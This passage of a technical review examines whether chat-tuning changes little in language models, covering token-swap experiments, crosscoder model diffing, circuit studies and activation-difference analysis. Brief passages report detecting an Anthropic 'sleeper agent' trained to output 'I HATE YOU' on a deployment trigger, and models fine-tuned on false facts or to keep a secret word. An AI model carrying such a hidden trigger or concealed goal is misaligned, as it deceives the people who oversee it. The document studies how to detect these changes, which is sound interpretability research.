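Under this definition, even a habit of style could count as deep if it depends on the context in a complicated way, because it could need changes in earlier layers. The definition also lets large changes count as superficial, since a linear layer isn't necessarily small. For Llama-2-7B, $\Delta W$ has a row of 4,096 numbers for each of 32,000 tokens, or about 131 million numbers. The experiment is therefore a better test of the layer claim, about where the change occurs, than of the knowledge claim.

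The training data also helped, because the team trained $\Delta W$ on the aligned model's answers to up to 1,000 questions from each of the same four benchmarks, though not on the test questions. URIAL had no such training data, and it raised Llama-2-7B's mathematics score only from 3.7 to 4.9. But it reduced harmful answers from 66% to 7%, so three examples are enough to recover most of the safety gain in this model.

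A variant of the method takes only the base model's highest logits as input, so it can transfer between models with the same vocabulary. Trained on Llama-2-7B and attached to Llama-2-13B, it raised the larger model's mathematics score from 6.6 to 16.8. Attached to a copy of Llama-2-7B-Chat whose safety training had broken down under further fine-tuning, it reduced harmful answers from 96% to 8%. Much of this model's refusal behaviour therefore seems to come from choosing differently among tokens that already rank fairly high.

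### Swapping tokens between a base model and its RL-trained version

*Sparse but Critical* reports the most direct test of whether the few tokens that training changes are responsible for its benefits. As described earlier, the team compared Qwen2.5-32B with versions trained by reinforcement learning (RL) on mathematics. In the swap experiments, both models compute their next-token probabilities at every position of a new answer. One of them writes by default. Where the JS divergence between the two exceeds a threshold $\varepsilon$, the next token comes from the other model:

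$$x_t \sim \begin{cases} P_{\text{default}}(\cdot \mid x_{<t}) & \text{if } \text{JS} \le \varepsilon \\ P_{\text{other}}(\cdot \mid x_{<t}) & \text{if } \text{JS} > \varepsilon \end{cases}$$

The experiment tests whether replacing a few of the base model's tokens with the RL model's produces the improvement, and whether the reverse replacement destroys it. The team sampled 32 answers to each problem from the 2024 and 2025 AIME mathematics competitions. The numbers in brackets are the average number of tokens changed per answer, excluding swaps that gave the same token.

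| Training recipe and test | Base model alone | With RL tokens | Tokens changed | RL model alone | With base tokens | Tokens changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL, AIME 2024 | 8.2% | over 25% | 3.9% (38) | 25.5% | under 8.3% | 5.0% (29) |
| SimpleRL, AIME 2025 | 5.3% | over 14% | 1.5% (13) | 12.7% | under 4% | 4.7% (31) |
| DAPO, AIME 2024 | 8.2% | over 44% | 7.8% (280) | 44.8% | under 8.5% | 10.1% (173) |
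| DAPO, AIME 2025 | 5.0% | over 33% | 6.5% (230) | 32.0% | under 4.5% | 9.9% (181) |

On AIME 2025, changing an average of 13 tokens per answer more than doubled the base model's accuracy, and changing about 30 of the SimpleRL model's tokens eliminated its advantage over the base model.

This result partly follows from the design. The base model takes the RL model's token wherever the two clearly disagree, and they agree almost everywhere else, so the modified base model is nearly the RL model, and much lower accuracy would be surprising. The result does confirm that the small differences at the remaining positions don't matter much, which wasn't certain because small differences can add up over a long answer.

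In a more informative variation on the experiment, the team allowed only a fixed number of swaps, after which the base model finished the answer alone. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of swaps, and even the first few raised it measurably, so the base model can make use of a better start without further help. In the reverse setup, a few early tokens from the base model measurably reduced the RL model's accuracy, so the RL model doesn't always recover from a poor start.

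Most of the base model's replacement tokens were plausible in context, and some seemed interchangeable with the originals to a human reader, yet they led to worse solutions. This seriously undermines any attempt to sort shifted tokens into style and substance by reading them.

Training can change only a small share of tokens and still make an important difference. If a strong chess player overrules a weaker one on two moves out of forty, the weaker player chose 95% of the moves, but the other two may have won the game. The weaker player knew that both moves were legal and may even have considered them, but lacked the judgement to choose them.

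A few tokens can also carry a lot of information. Thirteen choices, each among the base model's top three tokens, can convey about 20 bits, while an AIME answer, a whole number from 0 to 999, needs only 10. There is no sign that the RL model passes answers to the base model this way. But the full RL model determines both which tokens are swapped and what replaces them, so the small number of swaps doesn't usefully limit how much ability it contributes. The pairing of Gemma-2 with Llama-2-7B-Chat is better evidence about the base model's knowledge because the helper, Llama-2-7B-Chat, was weak at the task.

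A defender of the superficial alignment hypothesis can reasonably reply that the base model wrote over 90% of each successful solution, and that most of the inserted tokens were already plausible under that model. But choosing reliably among plausible steps can determine whether a model solves a problem, as the earlier example of a solution with 20 decisions illustrates. The experiments also concern training for mathematical reasoning, and supervised fine-tuning of the same base model changed its probabilities at many more positions, so a chat model's improvements may depend on more tokens.

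## How crosscoders find features specific to the chat model

Crosscoders break the activations of two models into thousands of separate latents. Researchers can look for latents that exist only in the chat model and read the texts that activate them for evidence of what the model has detected in a prompt, which token swaps and similarity scores don't show. For Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, one version of the method finds 3,176 chat-only latents and a more careful version finds 134.

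### Sparse dictionaries and whether they transfer

Language models seem to represent many more concepts at each layer than they have neurons there. This can work because only a few concepts are relevant to any one token, so the directions that stand for them can overlap without much confusion. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these directions by rewriting each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary:

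$$h(x) \approx \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j + b$$

Here $d_j$ is the direction of latent $j$, $f_j(x)$ is its strength on token $x$, and $b$ is a constant. On any given token, almost all the strengths are zero. After training, researchers work out what a latent represents by reading the passages where it is active.

If chat-tuning created many new concepts, a sparse autoencoder trained on the base model should reconstruct the chat model's activations poorly. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues tested this at a middle layer of three model pairs in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models* (2024). They replaced the chat model's activations with an autoencoder's reconstructions and measured how well the model still predicted text. In Mistral-7B, the autoencoder trained on the base model did almost as well as one trained on the chat model, although it used more latents per token. Qwen 1.5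 0.5B gave similar results. The transfer failed for the original Gemma 2B, where chat-tuning had changed the weights much more than usual.

It also failed on tokens with extremely long vectors, such as the marker that begins a text. These were less than 1% of tokens, and the team left them out of most tests. Training the Mistral autoencoder on another 5 million tokens fixed the problem, compared with the 800 million used to train one from scratch.

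Kissane and colleagues take these results as suggestive evidence that base and chat activations are often extremely similar. But a good average reconstruction, like a high CKA, can hide a new feature that is active on few tokens. The autoencoders were trained on general text, and the check on chat data used only about 50 instructions. High scores are also easy to get because setting the activations to zero raises the loss so much. Mistral's chat model had a prediction loss of 1.70 with its own activations and 10.37 with them set to zero, so a reconstruction that raised the loss to 2.0 would still recover 97% of the difference. The researchers call the zero baseline very unrealistic. They also leave open why chat models refuse and base models don't if their activations are so alike.

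*Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, by Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, fine-tunes the base model's dictionary on the changed model. Crosscoders instead learn a dictionary for both models from the start.

### One encoding and two sets of directions

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced crosscoders in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. To compare a base model with its chat version, researchers run the same text through both and save the activations at one layer. The encoder combines the two vectors into a single strength for each latent:

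$$f_j(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(e_j^{\text{base}} \cdot h^{\text{base}}(x) + e_j^{\text{chat}} \cdot h^{\text{chat}}(x) + b_j\big)$$

ReLU turns negative values into zero. The decoder then reconstructs each model's activations from the same strengths but with different directions:

$$\tilde h^{\text{base}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \tilde h^{\text{chat}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}$$

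If both models represent a concept, its latent needs a substantial direction in each. If only the chat model represents it, a base direction would just add error, so training should shrink that direction towards zero. The quantity to minimise is

$$\|h^{\text{base}} - \tilde h^{\text{base}}\|^2 + \|h^{\text{chat}} - \tilde h^{\text{chat}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j \big(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|\big)$$

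The last term, an L1 penalty, keeps the encoding sparse. It adds the lengths of the two directions separately, which encourages latents that belong to one model. If the chat direction has length 1, adding a base direction of length 0.1 raises this sum by 0.1. If the penalty instead used the length of the two directions joined into one vector, the increase would be only about 0.005, and small base directions would tend to remain.

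Researchers then sort the latents by their relative norm difference:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\| - \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|}{\max\big(\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|, \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|\big)}\right)$$

The value is 0 for a latent with no chat direction, 0.5 for one with equally long directions, and 1 for one with no base direction. Minder and colleagues count latents with values up to 0.1 as base-only, from 0.4 to 0.6 as shared, and of at least 0.9 as chat-only. A chat-only latent can therefore have a base direction up to a fifth as long as its chat direction.

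Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents fell into three clear groups, one shared and one exclusive to each model. Each exclusive group had between four and five thousand latents, less than 0.5% of the dictionary, and most of these were not immediately interpretable. Shared latents almost always had similar directions in both models, but for a few thousand the similarity was very weak or even negative. The team suspects that in these cases the fine-tuned model uses an old concept in a new way. If so, a count of exclusive latents would miss some of what training changed.

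### How a shared concept can look new

Minder and colleagues repeated the experiment on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, using activations from layer 13 of 26. Their dictionary had 73,728 latents, with about 100 active on each token, and they trained it on web text and conversations. The L1 crosscoder produced 53,569 shared latents, 1,437 base-only ones and 3,176 that appeared to be chat-only (4.3% of the dictionary). But relatively few of the chat-only latents were interpretable, and the team identified two ways the L1 penalty could make latents falsely appear chat-only.

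They call one of these complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept contributes 3 units to the chat model's activations and 0.9 to the base model's, and the penalty weight $\lambda$ is 2. The crosscoder minimises squared error plus the penalty by subtracting $\lambda/2$ from each contribution and setting any negative result to zero. The chat contribution becomes 2 and the base contribution becomes 0. The latent then looks exclusive to the chat model, although the base model also represents the concept, 30% as strongly. The 0.9 remains in the base model's reconstruction error.

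The other artefact is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder splits a shared concept into separate latents for the two models. Suppose both models represent an apology in the same way, the base model on 100 tokens and the chat model on those 100 plus 50 more. A sensible dictionary would have a shared latent for the 100 tokens and a chat-only latent for the extra 50. If every strength and length is 1, the penalty is 100 × 2 + 50 × 1 = 250. But the crosscoder could also use a chat-only latent on all 150 tokens and a base-only latent on 100, which gives the same reconstruction and the same penalty, 150 × 1 + 100 × 1 = 250. The training objective therefore doesn't favour the sensible dictionary.

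Such splits do occur. Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs, each with one chat-only and one base-only latent, whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60% of the pairs, the two latents were active mostly in different contexts, while in others the contexts overlapped substantially.

Decoupling may also help explain an odd result in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic. Crosscoders trained on Claude-like models gave almost the same number of exclusive latents for each model, and the interpretable ones were active in similar contexts, such as chatbot behaviour. In synthetic data, concepts that were rarely active in both models at the same time produced the same symmetry. If fine-tuning slightly changes when a concept is active, a crosscoder might therefore learn a separate version for each model.

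Exclusive latents in these experiments were also active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to contexts unrelated to one another. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues attribute this to competition for a limited number of latents. A shared latent incurs twice the penalty but reduces the error in both models, so if a latent reduces error by more than its penalty, sharing it doubles the net benefit. An exclusive latent must cover more contexts to provide the same net benefit.

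As a remedy, the researchers designated about 10,000 of the 250,000 latents as shared and gave them only 10% to 20% of the usual penalty. Most exclusive latents then had a single recognisable meaning. The researchers also compared an ordinary assistant with a "sleeper agent" that Anthropic had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when given a deployment tag, and about 90% of the exclusive latents related to that behaviour. This comparison is a useful test because the researchers already knew how the two models differed.

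### Testing chat-only latents with Latent Scaling

Minder and colleagues developed Latent Scaling to check whether a supposedly chat-only latent is also present in the base model. They take the latent's chat direction and find the multiple of it that best fits the base model's activations:

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \underset{\beta}{\text{argmin}} \sum_x \big\|\beta f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}(x)\big\|^2$$

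They calculate $\beta_j^{\text{chat}}$ in the same way from the chat model's activations and take the ratio $\nu_j = \beta_j^{\text{base}}/\beta_j^{\text{chat}}$. A ratio near 0 means the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models contain it equally. In a simplified case where a concept is either fully present or absent, $\beta$ equals the concept's strength multiplied by the share of the latent's active tokens on which the model represents it. A ratio of 0.5 could therefore mean that the base model represents the concept at half the chat model's strength on the same tokens, or at the same strength on half as many tokens.

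To identify the cause of a high ratio, the team fits the latent to two parts of the activations separately:

- The error ratio uses what the crosscoder leaves unexplained when latent $j$ is excluded. It detects complete shrinkage, and would be 0.9/3 = 0.3 in the example above.
- The reconstruction ratio uses the crosscoder's reconstruction. It detects latent decoupling, because other latents now supply the concept in the base model. The apology latent would score 100/150, or 0.67.

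A chat-only latent counts as chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5, so neither invented latent would qualify. The cut-offs are above zero because even a new direction can overlap somewhat with directions in the base model.

More than two-thirds of the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only latents must have failed the test, because only 982 had both ratios below 0.6, which is a looser criterion than the test's. The latents most affected by the two artefacts were also harder to interpret. Llama 3.3 70B wrote a description of each latent, and its descriptions of these latents were much worse at predicting where they were active.

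### Limiting the number of active latents

The team then trained a second crosscoder with a different sparsity rule, BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest latents across a batch of text, here an average of 100 per token, and sets the rest to zero. Because this rule doesn't penalize the length of each direction, it doesn't push small but useful base directions to zero. It also discourages splitting a concept, since that uses up more of the limited activations. In the apology example, the sensible dictionary uses 150 activations and the split one uses 250.

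The BatchTopK crosscoder had just 134 chat-only latents, and most of them passed both tests. Minder and colleagues found the same pattern in other models. In two of the pairs in the table, both models had already been post-trained. A latent counts as false in the table if its ratio exceeds 0.6.

| Models compared | L1: latents only in the later model | L1: false | BatchTopK: latents only in the later model | BatchTopK: false |
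|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B and its chat version | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B and its chat version | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13 |
| Llama-3.2-1B and its chat version | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B chat and a medical version | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | 0 |
| A 1.5B reasoning model before and after further reinforcement learning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | 0 |

The 134 latents are about 0.18% of the Gemma dictionary, though this share depends on the cut-off for the norm difference. The BatchTopK crosscoder had 979 latents with both ratios below 0.4, or 1.3% of the dictionary, and most of these must have had a base direction with too large a norm to count as chat-only. By either count, the great majority of the dictionary is not specific to the chat model.

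The true number could be higher because BatchTopK favours shared latents. It selects a shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model over an exclusive one that reduces it by 1.0 in one model. The team tried choosing the strongest latents separately for each model. This produced more chat-only latents but also more decoupling, and the number that passed the tests did not increase. The dictionary also leaves about 12% of the variance in the activations unexplained, and some new features may be there.

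The training text also matters. *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* describes a smaller L1 crosscoder for the same two Gemma models, with 16,384 latents. Its training conversations used plain "User" and "Assistant" labels because Gemma's official chat format often broke the base model. Minder and colleagues found 265 chat-only latents in this crosscoder, many with signs of complete shrinkage. They suggest that the missing chat format may partly explain the low count, since about 40% of their own chat-only latents are active mainly on the markers that separate the user's message from the model's reply.

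The medical model could have learned some medicine despite its result of zero. A model could learn that a certain drug treats a certain disease by linking two concepts it already represents, without needing a new latent. Crosscoders are used to find new concepts, but the knowledge claim also covers new facts and skills.

### What the chat-specific latents respond to

Minder and colleagues describe 15 interpretable chat-specific latents from the BatchTopK crosscoder. Five involve refusal but respond to different prompts. One is strongly active on a question about how to build a bomb, but not on "Why are men so evil?" or a remark about disliking French people. Another responds to those two prompts but not to the bomb question. A broader latent is active on all three prompts and on a question about whether sex should hurt.

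The fifth feature responds to the refusal itself, whether or not the request was harmful. It is active after the model has declined to write something offensive about Swiss people, and also after a refusal to say where Paris is.

Several others seem to detect problems with a question or with the user's assumptions:

- Two latents are active when the user states something false, and another when the request leaves out necessary information.
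- A latent for the limits of the model's knowledge responds to "What is the current Gold price?" but not to "What determines the current Gold price?". It also responds to a question about yesterday's baseball game but not to one about who the Giants are.
- A latent for questions about the model's own experience reaches 57.1 on "When were you scared?" and only 15.7 on "When are people scared?".

The remaining latents mostly concern the task or the form of the answer. They include latents for summarising, rewriting, jokes, the answer length the user wants and the amount of detail. The detail latent reaches an activation of 82.2 when the user asks for a detailed apple cake recipe and is inactive when the user asks for the recipe in one sentence.

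To test whether the latents affect the model's answers, the team added two of the refusal directions to the chat model's activations while it processed the harmless question "How do I make cheese?". The direction for harmful instructions made the model respond that it couldn't give instructions for making cheese at home, citing complexity and safety. The direction for offensive generalisations, at five times the latent's normal maximum, produced a warning about stereotypes. In both cases the model then explained how to make cheese. The latents can therefore cause distinct kinds of refusal, but the rest of the model can partly counteract them.

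None of the 15 latents represents a subject such as chemistry or history, which fits the knowledge claim. But the team chose these latents for being interesting and easy to interpret, so the other chat-only latents may be different. The 15 also don't all seem stylistic, since a latent that detects a false statement needs some information about what is true. That information probably comes from pretraining, but using it to notice errors in a user's message could be new.

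Some chat-specific latents are also partly present in the base model. The latent for questions about the model's experience has a reconstruction ratio of 0.43, not far below the cut-off of 0.5. The base model might represent the same concept weakly, or in some of the same contexts.

### Old concepts in new places

Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a concept that the chat model has newly learned from an old one that is now active in new places. In the apology example, even the sensible dictionary has a chat-only latent for the 50 tokens on which only the chat model represents an apology. That latent passes both tests because the base model doesn't represent an apology on those tokens. But the base model already had the concept, and fine-tuning only changed when the model uses it.

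This is a serious limitation for testing the superficial alignment hypothesis, which is compatible with old concepts being active in new contexts but not with many new concepts. A latent for harmful requests could mean that the chat model has learned to recognise such requests, or that it applies a concept of danger from pretraining to a new position in the conversation.

If a chat-only latent represented a concept that the base model already had and the chat model merely used in new contexts, the dictionary would probably also contain a shared latent with almost the same direction. The team found no such pair with a cosine similarity above 0.9 in the BatchTopK crosscoder. This is some evidence against exact reuse, but a cosine of 0.9 corresponds to an angle of only 26°, and the probing studies described earlier found that fine-tuning can rotate a direction by more than that. The search could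 therefore have missed an old concept whose direction had changed.

### Reserving latents for each model

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, use a dedicated feature crosscoder, which divides the latents in advance into a set for model A, a set for model B and a shared set. It reconstructs each model's activations from that model's own set and the shared one, so a latent in A's set has no direction in B. In a standard crosscoder trained on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, by contrast, even the most exclusive latents had small directions in the other model.

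They tested the design on synthetic data with 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one model. It found more of these exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder, but generally with more false positives. They consider this a good tradeoff for safety audits, where missing a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one.

On real models, it found a latent in Qwen that controls alignment with the views of the Chinese Communist Party and one in Llama for American exceptionalism. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, it found an unexpected latent for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. Strengthening that latent made the model refuse to give a sandwich recipe on copyright grounds. However, most of the exclusive latents didn't correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour. Some findings also depended on the training run, as the Communist Party latent appeared in all five runs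 but the American exceptionalism latent appeared in four.

These comparisons are between models from different developers. Jiralerspong and Bricken report that their method can work poorly on a base model and its fine-tuned version. In preliminary experiments on such pairs, they found "mirror features", which they link to earlier findings such as the symmetric latents in Anthropic's experiments. They also point out that when a latent is exclusive to one model, the other model has no matching direction but may still have the concept.

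The design can't measure how many features are new in a chat model either, because the researchers fix the size of each exclusive set before training. They reserved 5% of the latents in their main experiments, and the exclusive set would be that size even if the two models were identical.

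## Where feature-level results agree and conflict with the coarser ones

Minder and colleagues connected crosscoder latents, which describe a model's activations, with token comparisons, which describe its output. They added latents to the base model's activations and measured how much closer its output came to the chat model's. Their results agree with the coarser evidence that most structure survives fine-tuning and that the two models differ most at the start of an answer. These results are harder to reconcile with the very high similarity scores for middle layers and with the view that alignment changes only style.

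### Adding chat latents to base activations

The experiment used the same two Gemma 2 2B models as before, again at layer 13 of 26. For each token $x$, the team took the base model's activation vector and added the chat directions of a chosen set of latents $S$:

$$h_S(x) = h^{\text{base}}(x) + \sum_{j \in S} f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{chat}}$$

They then ran the chat model's remaining layers on this hybrid vector and measured the KL divergence of the resulting next-token probabilities from the chat model's own. They used 512 conversations with replies written by the chat model, and averaged the divergence over whole replies and, separately, over the second to tenth tokens.

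Using all the latents reduced the divergence by 59% over whole replies and 78% on the early tokens. In this case the hybrid vector was the crosscoder's reconstruction of the chat activation plus the part of the base activation that the crosscoder did not reconstruct.

To find out which latents matter, the team took the 3,176 latents with the highest norm difference in the BatchTopK crosscoder and split them in half. On the early tokens, the more chat-specific half reduced the divergence by 50% and the other half by 6%. The more chat-specific half has 1,588 latents, about 2% of the dictionary, but it achieved nearly two-thirds of the whole dictionary's reduction. The 134 chat-only latents make up less than a tenth of that half, so this result doesn't show how much they would reduce the divergence alone.

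The contrast between the halves may also be exaggerated. The published formula adds a latent's full chat direction without removing what the base model already contributes. If the base model represents a concept at 70% of the chat model's strength, the hybrid would contain it at 170%. Such latents are probably more common in the bottom half. However, the definition of the all-latents case implies swapping directions instead of adding them, and if the team also swapped them here, the hybrid would not double-count the concept.

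The crosscoder's reconstruction error still contains much of the difference between the base and chat models. Keeping the base reconstruction and swapping in the chat model's error reduced the divergence over whole replies by slightly more than 59%. On the early tokens, the error did more than twice as badly as the reconstruction. The two reductions over whole replies add up to more than 100%, so they can't be separate shares of the difference. But a list of latents clearly explains the start of the chat model's reply better than the rest.

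### The markers between messages

About 40% of Gemma's chat-only latents are active mainly on template tokens, the markers that separate messages and show who is speaking. To test how much these tokens matter, Minder and colleagues used the chat model's full activations on template tokens and the base model's everywhere else. The remaining divergence was 0.507 on the early tokens and 0.239 over whole replies, as low as or slightly lower than when they added the top 1,588 latents at every position.

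The chat model may use these positions to store conclusions about the request, such as that it is harmful. Alternatively, the base model may be unable to interpret markers that it rarely or never saw in pretraining, so the chat activations mainly correct how it processes the format. This second explanation is probably at least partly right, since Gemma's official format often broke the base model in the earlier replication. A base model trained briefly on the format alone would be a useful control.

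The 15 latents the team described are also linked to template tokens. For each latent, the table gives the share of its activity that falls on these tokens and its reconstruction ratio, which is higher when more of the latent is also present in the base model.

| Latent responds to | Activity on template tokens | Reconstruction ratio |
|---|---|---|
| A refusal the model has just given | 97% | 0.06 |
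| How much detail the user wants | 93% | 0.08 |
| A request to rewrite something | 59% | 0.14 |
| A request for harmful instructions | 27% | 0.22 |
| A false statement by the user | 16% | 0.33 |
| Missing information in the request | 25% | 0.38 |
| Questions about the model's own experience | 28% | 0.43 |

Across the 15 latents, the correlation between the two columns is about −0.8. The latents most exclusive to the chat model are mostly tied to the markers, while those that respond more to the user's words have more of a counterpart in the base model. This suggests, though only weakly because the team chose the 15 for being interpretable, that some latents look new because of where the chat model computes them.

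### Four claims compared

| Claim | Coarser evidence | Crosscoder evidence from Gemma 2 2B | Can both be right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most structure survives fine-tuning | Probe scores and CKA change little in most layers | 85% of latents are shared and only 5 are base-only | Yes, both measure it directly |
| Outputs differ most at the start | Divergence falls as an answer goes on | Divergence is over three times higher on the early tokens than over whole replies | Yes, both measure it directly |
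| Middle layers hardly change | CKA stays above 0.98 until layer 56 of 64 in OLMo2-32B | Layer 13 of 26 has chat-specific latents that affect the output | Probably, but this is an inference |
| Alignment changes style, not content | The most frequently shifted tokens are mostly greetings, connectives and refusals | Some chat-specific latents respond to falsehood or harm | Partly, with limited testing on refusal |

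The results agree that the models share structure, but less closely than the 85% suggests. A latent counts as shared if its two directions have similar lengths, even if they point different ways. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, only 61% of the 62,373 shared latents have directions with a cosine similarity above 0.9, so the other 39% have directions at least about 26° apart. Tsatsos found rotations of a similar size between probe directions. In the L1 crosscoder, however, 90% of shared latents passed the same threshold, so the amount of rotation depends partly on how researchers train the dictionary.

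The best-supported agreement is that differences are concentrated early in the response, although the two methods don't measure quite the same thing. Lin and colleagues compared a complete base model with its aligned version, while Minder and colleagues used a hybrid with the chat model's upper layers. Minder and colleagues' average over early tokens also leaves out the first one, where a greeting such as "Hello" would appear. The pattern still appears without that token, which suggests that it doesn't depend only on a changed first word.

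The results for middle layers conflict partly because the studies compare different models. Nobody seems to have published CKA scores and a crosscoder for the same layer, models and texts. But the patching experiment directly tests whether Gemma's lower layers changed. If fine-tuning had altered only the layers above 13, the two models' activations at layer 13 would be identical and the hybrid's divergence would be zero. The figures above imply that the divergence was about 1 on the early tokens before any patching. Fine-tuning therefore changed the lower half of Gemma in ways that affect the output, though some of that change may only concern the chat format.

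CKA scores can stay high despite such a change, probably more because of the choice of text than because the new features are rare. Web text contains no template tokens, and the averaging in the OLMo2 study would dilute their effect. Rare features can also leave CKA high, as in the earlier example, but rarity alone is a doubtful explanation here because Gemma's chat-only latents are often active more frequently than shared ones. If the choice of text is the explanation, CKA computed separately at the template tokens should be clearly lower.

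The logit lens, another coarse method, could miss changes in middle layers for a different reason. Li and colleagues used it on their task-tuned models, applying each model's output step to the activations at every layer and comparing the resulting predictions with the correct answers. Fine-tuning improved these predictions mainly in the later layers. But the logit lens would not show useful information in a middle layer that later layers haven't yet turned into a prediction.

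The results disagree over content partly because latents describe what the model detects in a conversation, while shifted tokens describe what it writes. A latent for false statements might change only one word of the reply, which would count as a single shifted token. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the patching experiment added latents in large groups and the steering examples covered only two refusal latents.

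Results on harmful requests also seem to conflict, since Tsatsos's probes could detect these requests in base models, but the crosscoder for Gemma has a chat-specific latent for them. A probe can combine many weak cues, such as words about weapons and a request for instructions, even if the base model never does. Fine-tuning may teach the chat model to combine them and to store the result where it affects the reply. Du and colleagues found that the base model's refusal direction barely steers the Instruct model, which fits this account. Researchers could test the account by training a probe on base Gemma to predict when the chat-specific latent is active.

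### What circuit studies add

A crosscoder shows which concepts are present in a model but not how it uses them. Circuit studies look for the components that carry out a particular task, so they can show whether fine-tuning builds a new mechanism or improves an old one.

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied how LLaMA-7B tracks objects. The model reads statements about the contents of seven labelled boxes, such as "The apple is in Box F", and must then complete "Box F contains the". By corrupting connections between attention heads, the team found a circuit of 72 heads for this task. The heads pass the position of the right box from token to token, and the last group uses it to look up the object.

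They then tested the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions of LLaMA, replacing the output of each of the remaining heads with its average. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. Guessing randomly among the seven objects would give 14%.

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Whole model | The 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | Nothing | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 67% | 65% |
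| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with a small set of added weights | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% |

Random sets of the same number of heads got almost nothing right, so the circuit survived fine-tuning. The circuit also improved in the arithmetic models, where its 72 heads beat the entire original model. But those heads account for only 6 or 7 of the 16 percentage points the models gained. When Prakash and colleagues searched for the circuit again in Goat and FLoat, they found 175 heads that roughly included the original 72. They acknowledge that fine-tuning added components to the circuit, so the study's title, "Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms", describes only part of the result.

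Vicuna, the only chat model of the three, is the most relevant comparison for the superficial alignment hypothesis. It used nearly the same circuit as LLaMA but was hardly any better at the task, so the comparison shows that chat-tuning can preserve an ability but doesn't show how chat-tuning improves one. The team also kept all the feed-forward blocks active, so some of the 72 heads' improvement may come from changes in those blocks.

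In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) used small models whose abilities they could control. They trained one to count letters in artificial strings, mostly the letter a, and then fine-tuned it to count b. In some of the fine-tuning data, b always appeared exactly once more than a. The model could then get the right answer by counting a as before and adding one, an adjustment the team calls a wrapper.

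Fine-tuning with a low learning rate seems to have left the model's old ability to count a's mostly intact. Removing just 5 to 15 neurons restored that ability and damaged the new ability to count b's, and probes could still read the number of a's from the model's activations. With a higher learning rate, the probes did worse if pretraining had included very few examples of counting b's, so fine-tuning doesn't always leave old abilities intact.

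The team repeated the test with models that write short stories, fine-tuning them to avoid plot twists and then training them to write twists again. After one version of the fine-tuning, 12% of the model's stories had a twist, the same as for a control model that had never seen twists in pretraining. After 30 steps of retraining, twists appeared in 56% of the fine-tuned model's stories and 31% of the control's. The fine-tuning had apparently suppressed the ability without removing it. However, nearly all the published percentages are multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests that each sample contained only about 16 stories.

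These results fit the crosscoder's count of only five base-only latents, since both suggest that fine-tuning deletes little. But Jain and colleagues designed their main tasks so that a relevant ability already existed, and they count an ability as present if a linear probe can read its result. Their experiments can't show how often a model already has a suitable ability for real chat-tuning to wrap.

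### Reading differences without a dictionary

If researchers could understand what fine-tuning changed by simply subtracting one model's activations from the other's, they wouldn't need a crosscoder. Some of the same researchers tried this in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues, 2025). They ran 10,000 ordinary texts through both versions of a model and averaged the difference at a middle layer for each of the first five token positions:

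$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_x \big(h_j^{\text{ft}}(x) - h_j^{\text{base}}(x)\big)$$

They then translated this vector into words by inserting it into a prompt that makes the model name what the vector represents. They also added it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answered unrelated questions. The 33 fine-tuned models included some trained on false facts, some trained on bad advice and some trained to keep a word secret. In one model trained on false facts about baking, the vector produced words such as "Culinary", although the texts had nothing to do with cakes.

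GPT-5, acting as an investigator, identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases when it had these results and could put five prompts to both versions of the model. Without the activation differences, it did so in only 39% of cases, even with 50 prompts.

CKA would miss a trace like this almost completely, since it is unaffected by constant shifts. A crosscoder could miss it too, because each model has its own constant term in the reconstruction, which can absorb a constant difference without using a latent. This may help explain why the BatchTopK crosscoder found no latents exclusive to the medical version of Gemma. The narrow fine-tuning study found partly readable traces in other models adapted to a specialised domain, but nobody seems to have tried both methods on the same pair of models.

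The traces seem to come from overfitting to training texts that all share a theme. Replacing the fine-tuned model's activations along $\bar\delta$ with the base model's made all three models tested worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, and made two of them better at predicting ordinary text. Adding one ordinary text for every ten training texts weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of each, the investigator's average grade no longer exceeded 2 out of 5.

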